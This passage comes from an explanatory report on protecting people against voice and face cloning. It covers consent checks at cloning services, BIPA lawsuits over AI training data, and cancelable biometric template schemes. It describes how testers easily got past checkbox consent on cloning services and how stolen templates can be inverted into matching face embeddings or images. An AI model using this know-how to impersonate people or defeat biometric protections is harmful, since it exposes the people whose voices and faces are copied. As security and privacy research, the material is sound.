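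Protective noise is most useful to someone who has published very little and expects a careless attacker. It is close to useless for a broadcaster who already has hundreds of hours of speech online.

### Asking for consent at the cloning service

A company that runs cloning on its own servers can see what a customer uploads and refuse the job. The weakest check is a box the customer ticks to say they have the right to use the voice. A stronger one requires the speaker to record a set statement. Google requires this for its custom voice products, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company. Speakers must declare "I am the owner of this voice" and agree to have a synthetic version made. Google also reviews each planned use.

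Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises an independent test from March 2025 of products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The testers used existing recordings of a Consumer Reports employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box or give a similar assurance (IT Brew, 2025). The testers easily made clones from public audio with these four products, which had no technical mechanism to check that the speaker had agreed (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). Descript required a recorded statement, but Consumer Reports noted that users could easily get around this. The companies may have tightened their checks since then.

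A recorded consent statement does little to prevent cloning unless the service compares the voice in it with the uploaded speech. Otherwise a customer can read the statement himself and upload somebody else's voice. The comparison is ordinary speaker verification, which clones can pass. An impostor could clone the voice with a different tool and have the clone read the statement, so the consent check also depends on how well the service detects synthetic speech.

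Services can also keep a list of public figures whom they refuse to copy. They have to check every upload against the list, and such checks can identify the wrong person, as the tests on cloned voice actors showed. A longer list would block more customers who happen to sound like someone famous, and no list will include the private people whom scammers want to imitate, such as a victim's daughter or a company's finance director.

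Opt-in likeness features suit private individuals better. The service blocks depictions of any real person who has not enrolled, and people who do enrol decide who may use their likeness. To do this, the service must stop impostors from enrolling as someone else and detect when a prompt or picture depicts a real person who has not enrolled. Consumer Reports tested only voice products, so its results don't show how well video services do this.

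None of these checks applies to a model that people run on their own computers. Jin and colleagues found 18 openly available cloning models, including Qwen3-TTS, for their main comparison, and they list several more. Running such a model requires no account, and no company sees the recording. The user can delete any consent check that the developer included in the code, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

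A developer's best chance to prevent copying is before it releases a model. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) states that Meta withheld the weights of its speech model Voicebox because of the risk of misuse. But withholding one model achieves little while others publish comparable ones. People can avoid consent checks by installing a published model, so the checks mostly stop those who won't make that effort.

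### Rules on collecting biometric data

American plaintiffs use Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act more than any other law against companies that collect voices and faces. Before a private company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and may not sell it.

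The Act is effective mainly because individuals can enforce it. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. They do not have to show that they lost money. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan is a separate violation, so an employee who clocked in by fingerprint several times a day could in theory have thousands of claims.

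The legislature changed this in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits only one violation, and the person can recover at most once. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for the release.

Potential damages remain large. In a case about Amazon's Alexa, the judge said that a class could include nearly 1.2 million people in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint, Legal Newsline reports. At $1,000 each, damages would come to almost $1.2 billion. The users had agreed to let Amazon create and store a "Voice ID", but they complain that the prompts never used the word "voiceprint" or any other term from the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), according to the law firm Duane Morris. The judge called consent a "close call" and let the case continue, according to Taft's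 *Amazon Alexa Users’ BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*.

European law depends more on why the data are processed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as the result of specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A developer that trains a speech model without trying to identify anyone can therefore argue that Article 9 does not apply. A company still needs a legal basis to use an ordinary voice recording, because the recording is personal data, but that basis does not have to be consent.

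### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

The Illinois Act protects voiceprints but does not define the word. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a voiceprint as the result of analyzing vocal characteristics that can distinguish a particular speaker, as opposed to a simple recording. Two cases show how courts have tried to tell the two apart.

In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer sued over an AI voice assistant at drive-through restaurants. McDonald's replied that the system only interpreted what people said. According to the company Kaamel, the court stated in 2022 that no single characteristic such as pitch, volume or accent can uniquely identify a person. But the customer had also alleged that the system measured voices mechanically and used the measurements to recognise repeat customers. The court found this enough to infer that McDonald's had collected voiceprints, and let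 the case proceed.

*Delgado v. Meta* concerns audio that people recorded through Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it collected recordings rather than voiceprints. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that Judge Susan Illston rejected that argument for the time being when Meta first tried to have the case dismissed. Meta later added that it had never used the plaintiff's recordings to identify her. In June 2026 Illston again refused to end the case, finding a factual dispute over whether Meta's voice-processing systems, together with its account data, could identify users (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*). A company therefore cannot count on escaping the Act merely because it never tried to identify anyone, although the ruling does not establish that Meta broke the law.

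In May 2026, several groups of plaintiffs sued large technology companies in Illinois over the recordings used to train voice models. The plaintiffs in Loevy & Loevy's *Microsoft BIPA Complaint* (2026) include broadcasters and a narrator of more than two hundred audiobooks, who say Microsoft never asked for their consent. Journalists and podcasters accuse Nvidia of taking voiceprints from publicly available recordings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). The article also mentions similar suits by musicians against Google and the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs. The plaintiffs suing Google point to the company's consent statement and argue that if it knows how to ask customers who want a synthetic voice, it could have asked the people whose voices it trained on.

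These cases are harder than *Delgado* and *Carpenter* because a developer can train a speech model without wanting to know who is speaking. The plaintiffs' best argument is that a model has to learn what distinguishes speakers in order to imitate them, and many systems do this with the same kind of embedding that speaker-verification systems use. Podcasts and audiobooks also usually name the speaker, so linking a voice to a person would be easy. The companies can answer that a model trained on a huge number of voices doesn't have to store a separate voiceprint of any one of them. The plaintiffs have a reasonable chance if the ability to identify someone is enough, as *Delgado* suggests it might be, but they will probably lose if a court requires actual identification, as the companies will want.

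If the plaintiffs in the Google case won, they would get money and some control over future collection. They want the company to stop collecting biometric identifiers from Illinois recordings without consent and to destroy the voiceprints it has taken from them, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. Winning would not stop a stranger from cloning their voices, because a zero-shot model can copy speakers who were never in its training data, and a scammer using a podcast clip is unlikely to follow a rule requiring written consent.

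## Cancelable biometrics and how they replace a stored template

A company that collects biometrics lawfully, with everyone's written consent, can still have its database stolen. Enrolling everyone again does little good if the new templates are nearly the same as the stolen ones. With *cancelable biometrics*, the operator uses a key to deliberately transform each person's features, and stores only the result. After a theft, the operator chooses a new key, makes new templates and stops accepting the old ones.

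At each login, the system applies the same transform to the new sample and compares the result with the stored, transformed template, so it never has to undo the transform. Rathgeb and Uhl point out that with ordinary encryption, a system has to decrypt the template for every comparison, which exposes it at each login.

### What a protected template has to do

The usual standard for judging template protection is ISO/IEC 24745, whose current edition is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). *Irreversibility* means that a protected template reveals nothing about the biometric data behind it. *Unlinkability* means that nobody can tell whether two protected templates, say one from a bank and one from a gym, belong to the same person. *Renewability* means that an operator can make many unlinkable templates from one person's samples and still recognise the person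 with any of them. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) compares renewability to resetting a password.

*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (Bhatta, King and Bowyer, 2025) lists preserved accuracy as a fourth requirement, meaning that a protected system should make about as few errors as an unprotected one. For performance tests, ISO/IEC 24745 refers to a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30136.

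These requirements conflict. The more detail a template keeps, the better a system can recognise its owner, but the more a thief learns by stealing it. Many designers therefore accept less than strict irreversibility. Rathgeb and Uhl require only that reconstructing the original template be computationally hard, and a scheme can meet that requirement while still revealing a fair likeness.

ISO/IEC also defines *revocability*, the ability to stop a particular template from working, for instance by putting it on a revocation list. An operator that issues a new template but still accepts the old one has renewed the template without revoking the old one.

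The standard divides a renewable template into a *pseudonymous identifier* and *auxiliary data*. The system compares the identifier, which represents the person only within one service, and uses the auxiliary data to help recompute it from a new sample. An operator can store the two separately, so that a thief has to break into both places.

### Distorting the picture

The idea of cancelable biometrics comes from Ratha, Connell and Bolle's *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001). They proposed deliberately distorting fingerprint and face images in a way that the system can repeat at every login. Each service would use its own distortion, so its templates would not match those of any other service.

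One such distortion lays a grid over a fingerprint and moves the cells to new positions. Several cells may land on the same spot, and then nobody can tell from the result where a given ridge came from. Another distortion bends the image smoothly so that some parts fold over others.

Rathgeb and Uhl describe a scheme by Ang and colleagues for fingerprints, which software records as *minutiae*, the points where ridges end or split. The system draws a line through the centre of the print at an angle set by the key, and reflects every point below the line to the other side. A thief who steals the template sees only points above the line and cannot tell which ones were reflected. To reissue the template, the operator changes the angle.

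If the distorted image is still an image, the operator can keep using its existing comparison software, but accuracy usually falls. The system has to line up every new print in the same way before distorting it, and fingers rarely land on a scanner at the same angle twice. Bhatta and colleagues add that these transforms are unstable near sharp boundaries. A point just inside one grid cell at enrolment may fall just outside it at login, and the transform then sends it somewhere else. One later fingerprint version by Ratha's group rejected rightful users 15% of the time, according to Rathgeb and Uhl's survey.

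### BioHashing

Modern face and voice systems work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers and are easier to transform than pictures. BioHashing, which Teoh and colleagues first developed for faces, turns an embedding into a short string of bits.

The system starts from a feature vector *x*. In the original design this came from two mathematical transforms of a face image, chosen to ignore facial expression, position, rotation and size, but a neural embedding can take its place. A secret number, the seed, generates a set of random vectors of the same length as *x*. A standard procedure called Gram–Schmidt then makes them orthonormal: it removes from each vector whatever overlaps with the earlier ones and scales it to length 1. Each of the resulting vectors *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on therefore measures something that the others do not. For each one, the system multiplies it with *x*, number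 by number, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold τ:

b_i = 1 if x · r_i > τ, and b_i = 0 otherwise.

The string of bits is the template. To compare two templates, the system counts the positions where they differ (their *Hamming distance*) and accepts the person if the count is low enough.

As a toy example with four numbers and a threshold of 0, suppose a person enrols with x = (0.8, 0.1, −0.5, 0.3) and later logs in with a slightly different sample, (0.7, 0.2, −0.5, 0.35). The table gives the sum for each key vector and the resulting bit.

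| Key vector | Enrolment | Later sample | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old key: ½ (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Old key: ½ (1, −1, 1, −1) | −0.05 | −0.175 | 0 |
| Old key: ½ (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.55 | 0.525 | 1 |
| Old key: ½ (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.675 | 1 |
| New key: ½ (−1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.45 | −0.325 | 0 |
| New key: ½ (−1, −1, 1, −1) | −0.85 | −0.875 | 0 |
| New key: ½ (−1, 1, −1, −1) | −0.25 | −0.175 | 0 |
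| New key: ½ (−1, −1, −1, 1) | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0 |

Under the old key, both samples give 1011, so their Hamming distance is 0 and the system accepts the login. If somebody steals the code 1011, the operator reissues the template by negating the first number in each key vector. Both samples of the same, unchanged face now give 0000, so the person can log in as before. The stolen code differs from the new one in three of four bits, so it no longer matches.

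A real operator would draw entirely new vectors, since a small, regular change to the key could let someone link the old and new codes. The operator would also use far more than four bits, because a random guess matches a four-bit code one time in sixteen.

A small change in the sample can flip a bit whose sum is close to the threshold. If the third number in the enrolment sample were −0.35 instead of −0.5, the second sum would rise from −0.05 to 0.025, and the code under the old key would be 1111, so the system has to tolerate some differences. With a threshold of 0 and a randomly drawn key vector, the chance that two samples get different bits is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The two samples in the example are about 8 degrees apart, so roughly 5% of their bits would differ in a long code. Embeddings of two unrelated people are typically close to 90 degrees apart, so about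 half of their bits differ.

This lets an operator convert a cosine similarity threshold directly into a limit on differing bits. A similarity of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so an operator who accepted scores of 0.60 or more could instead accept codes that differ in up to about 30% of their bits. The conversion holds only on average and is less precise for short codes. The number of orthonormal vectors cannot exceed the number of features, so an embedding of 512 numbers gives at most 512 bits.

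In the original scheme, each user carried the seed on a token and presented it together with their face. Researchers reported error rates of zero for several early versions, but only by assuming that impostors did not have the victim's token. Someone who has both the key and the code knows which side of each key vector's dividing plane the original embedding lies on, and can use this to approximate the embedding. Rathgeb and Uhl class BioHashing as *biometric salting*, in which the key has to stay secret, rather than as a non-invertible transform, which should protect the biometric even if the key leaks. Salting usually preserves accuracy better, but non-invertible transforms are more secure.

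The operator also needs a fresh sample to reissue a template. It cannot calculate the new template, 0000, from the old one, 1011, because it deleted the embedding after enrolment. It could keep the embeddings to spare people a second visit, but then a thief could steal them.

### Shuffling, filtering and hashing

Some transforms only rearrange the template. An iris code is a grid of bits, often 2,048, and software compares two codes by Hamming distance. If the operator shuffles the rows of both codes in the same secret order, the distance and the accuracy stay the same. Each row also stays intact, so the system can still correct for a tilted head by sliding the rows sideways. But anyone who learns the order can undo the shuffle, so this protection too depends on a secret.

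Bhatta and colleagues also mention Bloom filters, a compact way of recording which items belong to a set. To use one on an iris code, the system cuts the grid into blocks and reads each column of a block as a binary number. It then marks the corresponding position in a row of zeros, so a column reading 0101 marks position 5. Identical columns leave only one mark, and the filter doesn't record the order of the columns, so a thief cannot simply rebuild the block. Ignoring the order also means a slightly rotated eye still gives nearly the same marks. The operator can renew the template by combining the columns with a different secret string before reading them.

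Two recent schemes also renew a template by combining it with a replaceable string, using XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. In *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026), the system first uses classifiers to turn a sample into a code *T*. It combines this with a string *I* that belongs to the application and stores only a hash:

P = h(T ⊕ I).

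To reissue the template, the operator replaces *I* and enrols the person's biometric again, without retraining the classifiers. Even someone who knows *I* cannot reverse the hash and has to guess *T*. However, the hashes match only if the classifiers produce exactly the same code from every sample of a person, which is difficult.

*ChaRVoC* (2026), a system for voices, hashes the key instead of the biometric. It stores H(k) ⊕ T(v), where *k* is the key and *T(v)* is a code computed from the voice. Changing the key changes the template. But anyone who learns the key can recover the voice code from the stored template by XORing it with H(k), so the scheme's security depends on how much that code reveals. *ChaRVoC* includes a proof that nobody can recover the exact recording from the code, because the calculation is not invertible. The proof offers limited protection, since an attacker needs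 only a recording that produces the same code.

### Switching to another face model

Bhatta and colleagues found a way to renew face templates without adding a transform. Because training starts from random values, two neural networks with the same design and training pictures can recognise faces equally well but map them to quite different embeddings. An embedding from one network therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with one from the other.

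The researchers trained each of three network designs ten times. The ten versions of the largest conventional network, ResNet-100, averaged 97.49% accuracy on five standard benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. The vision transformer, a newer design, averaged 96.95% and varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the researchers consider it less suitable. The versions need to be equally accurate so that an operator can keep the same threshold when it moves someone from one version to another.

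They then compared two pictures of the same person, taking one embedding from each of two versions. In all 45 pairings of the ten versions, every score for two pictures of one person was below the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which was 0.38 for one version. Two pictures of one person typically scored lower across versions than pictures of two different people did within one version. The detailed results are for photographs of white and African-American women, groups for which face recognition is generally less accurate.

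To revoke a template, the operator assigns the person to a version of the model that has not leaked and computes a new embedding from a new or archived photograph. The operator must also keep a list of who is on which version. Training each version took 10 to 18 hours on four graphics cards, but an operator can train spare versions in advance. Bhatta and colleagues note that operators already recompute everyone's templates when they upgrade their software. However, if an operator keeps an archive of photographs, attackers could steal that too.

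The experiment shows that a stolen embedding stops working if a thief submits it unchanged after the model is switched. A thief might instead rebuild the face from the embedding and show the picture to the new model. Bhatta and colleagues argue that this requires precise knowledge of the original model and its training. But *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that reconstructed faces from unprotected templates without access to the model's internal parameters. The experiment is therefore better evidence that switching models revokes a stolen template than that the template cannot be turned back into a face.

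Bhatta and colleagues call the Illinois Act's "no recourse" finding a misunderstanding. They are right about stored templates, which can be replaced, but they also assume that almost everyone's face is already public and rely on other defences to stop impostors who use a photograph.

### Binding a key to a biometric

Biometric cryptosystems, the other main family of template protection, use the biometric to recover a secret key, which the service then checks. Every bit of the key must be correct, so these systems need *error-correcting codes* to remove the differences between samples. These codes, developed for noisy communication lines, allow only certain strings, called codewords. The codewords differ enough from each other that a receiver can still identify which one was sent after a few bits have flipped.

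In *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme*, first published in 1999, Juels and Wattenberg (2013) proposed treating the biometric itself as a damaged codeword. Their smallest example code has two codewords, 000 and 111, and corrects one error by majority vote.

Suppose an enrolment sample gives the bits 101. The system picks a random codeword, say 111, and computes the difference, 010. It stores this difference and a hash of 111, and discards the rest. At the next login the sample is 100, with the last bit wrong. The system applies the stored difference and gets 110, which the majority vote corrects to 111, so the hash matches and the person gets in. A stranger whose sample is 010 would get 000, and the hash would not match. The operator can renew the template by picking a new codeword when the person enrols again.

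In this example, a thief who reads the stored difference learns that the sample was either 010 or 101, because there are only two codewords. That leaves one unknown bit instead of three. A code that corrects more errors must have fewer codewords for its length, so a system that tolerates more variation between samples keeps less of the sample secret.

Real systems use much longer codes. Rathgeb and Uhl describe one by Hao and colleagues that binds a 140-bit key to a 2,048-bit iris code. One error-correcting code repairs scattered errors, and another repairs bursts of errors from local distortions. In a test with 700 images of 70 eyes, the system rejected 0.47% of genuine attempts and accepted no impostors. But 70 eyes are far too few to show that the key is as hard to guess as 140 random bits. Rathgeb and Uhl cite a limit that links the two:

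k ≤ −log₂(FAR),

where *k* is the length of the key in bits and FAR is the false acceptance rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 the limit is about 13 bits, while common encryption keys have 128. The reason is easy to see. If one stranger in 10,000 can unlock the key by chance, a thief who has the stored data can try 10,000 strangers' samples on a computer and will probably find one that works.

Fingerprints need a different construction because their minutiae are an unordered set of points. In a *fuzzy vault*, which Juels and Sudan introduced in 2002, the key determines a curve. The system places the person's real minutiae on the curve and hides them among many false points off it. A new scan of the same finger identifies enough of the real points to reconstruct the curve and recover the key.

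Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, gave this approach a general form. A fuzzy extractor consists of two procedures. The first takes a sample *w* and produces a key *R* and a helper string *P*, which need not be secret. The second takes a later sample *w′* and the helper string, and returns exactly the same key if *w′* is close enough to *w*:

Gen(w) = (R, P), and Rep(w′, P) = R if the distance between w and w′ is at most t.

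An error-correcting step recovers the original sample from the new one, and an extraction step condenses it into a key, *R*. The extraction is necessary because some patterns of features are more common than others, and an attacker would try those first. Dodis and colleagues require the key to look almost perfectly random even to someone who has the helper string, *P*. A server can then store *P* and a one-way function of *R*, much as it would store a hashed password.

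Their definition does not cover what happens if the key itself leaks. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) also gives an example that satisfies the definition even though its key is just the biometric input, rounded off. Real systems usually avoid this by hashing the result to get the key.

The other gap affects renewal, because Dodis and colleagues did not consider an attacker who collects several helper strings made from related samples of the same person. These strings are created when someone enrols with several services or gets a new key after a leak. Cryptographers have since designed reusable fuzzy extractors for this situation, so an operator who wants renewable templates should ask for one.

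### BlowLive, and a trait that its owner can change

All these methods replace a key or a template, but not the trait itself. *BlowLive* (Chekole, Halim and colleagues, 2026) combines a fuzzy extractor with a trait that people can, at least in principle, change at will. The user blows at a phone for a few seconds while the front camera takes a picture of their face. One neural network turns the sound of the blowing into 128 numbers, and another does the same for the face. The system combines the two sets of numbers, turns each number into a bit depending on whether it is above or below the median, and passes the bits to the fuzzy extractor.

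If the key leaks, the system generates a new one from random numbers. If the biometric data leak, the user can choose a new way of blowing and enrol it. Chekole and colleagues acknowledge that the face cannot be replaced, so only half of the combined biometric changes.

The test covered 50 people, each of whom took part in 10 to 12 sessions. The reported accuracy for blowing alone was 99.56%, but at that setting the system wrongly rejected 7.6% of genuine attempts. A stricter setting had the same accuracy and rejected 14.4%. Accuracy stayed high despite these rejections because the test included about fifty times as many impostor attempts as genuine ones, so mistakes with genuine users hardly affected the average. At the most lenient setting, the system rejected no genuine attempts but accepted 0.93% of impostor attempts, far more than the 0.01% that face systems often aim for.

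Faces alone and faces combined with blowing both reached 100% on this small group at the most lenient setting, so the experiment cannot show how much blowing adds.

The system also tries to detect recordings. The phone emits a 20 kHz tone, too high for most adults to hear, and moving air shifts the tone's frequency slightly in a way a loudspeaker does not. With a threshold set for each user, the system caught all the played-back recordings and rejected 1.08% of live attempts. Chekole and colleagues expect this to work against AI-generated blowing sounds as well, but they tested only playback.

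Chekole and colleagues also argue for revocability without testing it. They did not ask participants to adopt a second way of blowing and check that the first one stopped working. It is unclear how many distinct patterns one person can invent and then repeat reliably months later. Someone with only three or four would soon run out, much as people run out of fingers. Another weakness is that the system keeps the key itself on the server, whereas Dodis and colleagues would store only a one-way function of it.

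### Comparing templates without decrypting them

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with numbers that it cannot read. If a server holds encrypted versions of 3 and 5, it can add them to get an encrypted 8 without learning any of the three numbers. A server can also compare embeddings this way, because the main part of cosine similarity is a sum of products. It multiplies each encrypted number in the template by the corresponding number in the new embedding and adds the results to get an encrypted score, which is the only value that needs decrypting.

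The method keeps almost all of the accuracy, but it can be extremely slow. In *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026), one comparison of two iris codes took nearly five minutes with encryption and 0.003 seconds without it. The distance between two images of the same eye was 0.1627 with or without encryption. For two different people, it was 0.4701 with encryption and 0.4703 without.

Kim and colleagues made encrypted search fast by simplifying the embeddings. In each stored embedding of 512 numbers, their system, IDFace, changes the 341 with the largest absolute values to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0. With only these values, the server can add and subtract instead of multiplying, which is much faster on encrypted data. IDFace also packs several templates into each encrypted number and processes them together.

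On a desktop processor, IDFace searched a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds at its fastest setting, compared with 63 milliseconds for an unprotected search. Kim and colleagues estimate that a straightforward earlier method would have needed more than three days. They measured speed on random vectors and accuracy on real faces. On one demanding benchmark, with false alarms held to 1%, IDFace at its fastest setting found the right person in 95.2% of searches, compared with 96.4% without protection.

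IDFace needs two servers. One stores the encrypted templates and computes the scores. The other holds the secret key, decrypts the scores and reports the best match if it is above the threshold. A thief who breaks into the first server gets only data that look random. But that server receives each new face embedding unencrypted when someone uses the system. Kim and colleagues think encrypting these embeddings would be excessive if the aim is to protect stored templates.

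They also count IDFace as revocable, because encrypting the same embedding twice gives two results that nobody can link without the key. But a thief who also gets the key can recover the original embeddings, and encrypting them again under a new key does not change them. With a cancelable template, the operator can at least make the stolen version stop matching. An operator can also combine the two methods by transforming the embeddings and then encrypting the result.

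*BioZKFHE* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on a single key holder by dividing the secret key among a committee. No member can decrypt anything alone, and a minimum number must cooperate to decrypt a result. The user's device encrypts the new embedding before sending it, so the server never receives it in readable form. The server must also prove mathematically that it calculated the scores correctly, which stops it from inventing a match. A search of 10,000 to 40,000 templates took about 22 to 44 seconds, including the proofs. This is too slow for an airport gate but may be acceptable for a one-time check of whether a new customer has already enrolled under another name.

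## What template protection has withstood, and why it does not stop a copied face or voice

Most template protection depends on a key, so test results depend on whether the impostor has it. Researchers usually test a *normal* scenario, in which the impostor does not know the victim's key, and a *stolen-key* scenario, in which the impostor has the key and applies it to their own face. *MLP-Hash* (2022), which presents a method related to BioHashing, describes the normal scenario as the one to expect in most cases.

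### Accuracy with a secret key and with a stolen one

Results for the normal scenario often look almost perfect because the test mostly confirms that people have different keys. In BioHashing, for example, two people with unrelated keys get codes that differ in about half their bits, even if the people look exactly alike. In the stolen-key scenario, both samples go through the same transform, so the system can tell the people apart only by their faces.

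Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*. They work for the biometrics organisation Simprints, the Swiss research institute Idiap and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They wanted a system that aid workers could run on cheap phones without an internet connection, and they assumed that a thief who takes a phone gets everything on it, including the keys. In an earlier case, the Taliban took control of Afghanistan, obtained biometric devices that the US Army had left behind and used them to find out who had a relationship with the Army.

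The researchers assessed three approaches but tested only the one they chose, PolyProtect, so the study does not compare the three by experiment. They ruled out homomorphic encryption because it requires a lot of computation for a cheap phone, and because a thief who takes the phone would also get the decryption key. Hashing methods, including fuzzy commitment, tend to lose accuracy, and some have turned out to be fragile.

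PolyProtect takes seven consecutive numbers from an embedding and combines them into one:

p = c₁·v₁^e₁ + c₂·v₂^e₂ + … + c₇·v₇^e₇.

The multipliers *c* are whole numbers between −100 and 100, and the exponents *e* are the numbers 1 to 7 in random order. Together they form the person's key. The system then moves on to the next seven numbers, which may overlap with the previous seven. More overlap gives a longer template that keeps more detail.

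The test used photographs of 942 people in Ethiopia and fingerprints of 119 people in Ghana. The table gives the results for an overlap of four numbers.

| | Rightful users rejected, faces (FMR 0.01%) | Equal error rate, fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.73% | 40.21% |
| PolyProtect, key secret | 4.35% | 6.19% |
| PolyProtect, key stolen | 8.05% | 40.64% |

The fingerprint software barely worked on these dusty outdoor scans, with an equal error rate close to the 50% that guessing would give. Secret keys lowered the rate to about 6% without making the software any better at recognising fingers, and the improvement disappeared when the keys were stolen. A buyer who saw only the middle row would wrongly think the fingerprint system was usable.

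For faces the loss is moderate, and it also affects some legitimate uses. When a phone searches a database to identify someone, the right key is not known in advance. The phone has to transform the new sample with every stored key and compare each result with the template made with that key, much as in the stolen-key test. It ranked the right person first in 96.5% of searches, compared with 98.1% without protection.

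Security proofs can rest on the same assumption. Kim and colleagues analyze IDFace, the encrypted search system described earlier, against an attacker who has the encrypted database but not the secret key.

### Guessing sex and ethnicity from a template

Face embeddings contain information about sex, age and ethnicity, which a thief may be able to extract without rebuilding the face. Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025), in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, tested this on 6,000 people, divided equally between two sexes and three ethnic groups. They trained a classifier on protected templates. While the keys were secret, the classifier did no better than chance (50% for sex and 33% for ethnicity). The table gives its accuracy with stolen keys.

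| Protection | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| BioHashing | 87% | 79% |
| MLP-Hash | 76% | 66% |
| Index-of-Maximum hashing | 70% | 54% |

Index-of-Maximum hashing multiplies the embedding by sets of random vectors and stores only which vector in each set gives the largest result. It discards more information than BioHashing does, which may be why it reveals less.

Melzi and colleagues then removed some of this information before applying the transform. Their method splits the embedding into components, trains decision trees to predict sex, age and ethnicity, removes the component most useful for those predictions, and repeats. Combined with BioHashing, it made the predictions less accurate than either protection did alone, most clearly over the first 350 or so removals from an embedding of 512 numbers. Removing components also makes it harder to recognise people, so the operator has to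 decide how much recognition accuracy to give up. BioHashing did not add to that loss.

### Measuring whether templates can be linked

To test unlinkability, Stragapede and colleagues made ten templates per person under different keys and compared all of them. If two templates of one person score no higher than templates of two different people, the scores do not help anyone link them. The usual measure runs from 0 (fully unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable). Unprotected face embeddings scored 0.757 and PolyProtect templates about 0.078. Rejecting keys that produced similar templates lowered the PolyProtect score slightly, to between 0.062 and 0.077.

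Unprotected fingerprint embeddings had a linkability score of only 0.277, probably because the software could hardly match two scans of the same finger. A low score is therefore weak evidence of privacy unless recognition accuracy is reported with it.

The test also compares templates in their protected form. A thief with the keys to two databases could try to undo both transforms and compare the embeddings, so unlinkability after a full breach depends on whether the templates can be inverted.

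### Recovering the embedding

In theory, PolyProtect is irreversible. A version that combines five numbers at a time without overlap turns an embedding of 512 numbers into a template of 103, which infinitely many embeddings could produce. But a thief needs only an embedding close enough to the original to pass the threshold.

Stragapede and colleagues attacked their templates with a numerical solver, a program that starts from guesses typical of real faces and adjusts them until they produce the stolen template. They gave the solver the keys, but with overlaps of up to three numbers it never recovered a face embedding close enough to match. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it succeeded for 34.6% of templates with an overlap of five and 98.2% with an overlap of six. An overlap of six also gave the best recognition, because the detail that helps the solver also helps a system recognise someone.

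The solver did better when it had several templates made from one embedding under different keys. So if a template is renewed, a thief who steals both the old and the new one has more information than either gives alone.

Two of PolyProtect's inventors later helped to find a stronger attack. In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) solved only for the embedding's direction, which is enough because cosine similarity ignores length. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 68.5% to 100% of templates with random keys, depending on the photographs, the face model and the overlap.

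They propose that the operator attack each template before using it. The operator draws a random key, runs the solver, and discards the key if the solver succeeds. This reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in every test. With one face model at the recommended setting, the operator had to discard an average of 442 keys per person, which took half an hour of computing. Recognition also became less accurate, with the FNMR rising from 0.1% to about 1.5% for studio photographs, and from 1.1% to between 5.8% and 8.5% for infrared pictures taken in a car.

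The Ethiopian study used the older solver, so its templates might not withstand the newer one. It also combined seven numbers at a time instead of five, so the newer solver's success rates do not directly apply to it.

Separate keys also make it harder for aid agencies to find people who have enrolled twice to collect a double ration, because unlinkability makes one person with two keys look like two people. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026), gave everyone the same key and found three ways of choosing a shared key that still resists the solver. An agency could then search for duplicates, but it could no longer give one person a new key without re-enrolling everybody else or losing the ability to compare that person with them. The accuracy figures for stolen keys would also be more relevant, because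 everyone's template would go through the same transform.

### Rebuilding a face

To use a stolen face template at a login, a thief usually needs a picture. One way to get it is to train a neural network to turn templates back into faces, using public photographs and the templates computed from them. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes the attacker can submit photographs to the target system and see the resulting templates, but doesn't know how the system works inside.

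In *Breaking Template Protection*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) trained such a network for several protection methods, assuming the attacker also has the key. The table gives the share of pictures that two face-recognition models accepted at an FMR of 0.1%, using a collection of mostly celebrity photographs.

| Picture | ArcFace | RepVGG |
|---|---|---|
| Another real photograph of the person | 96.4% | 58.1% |
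| Rebuilt from an encrypted template | 95.9% | 60.6% |
| Rebuilt from a BioHashing template | 92.7% | 56.3% |
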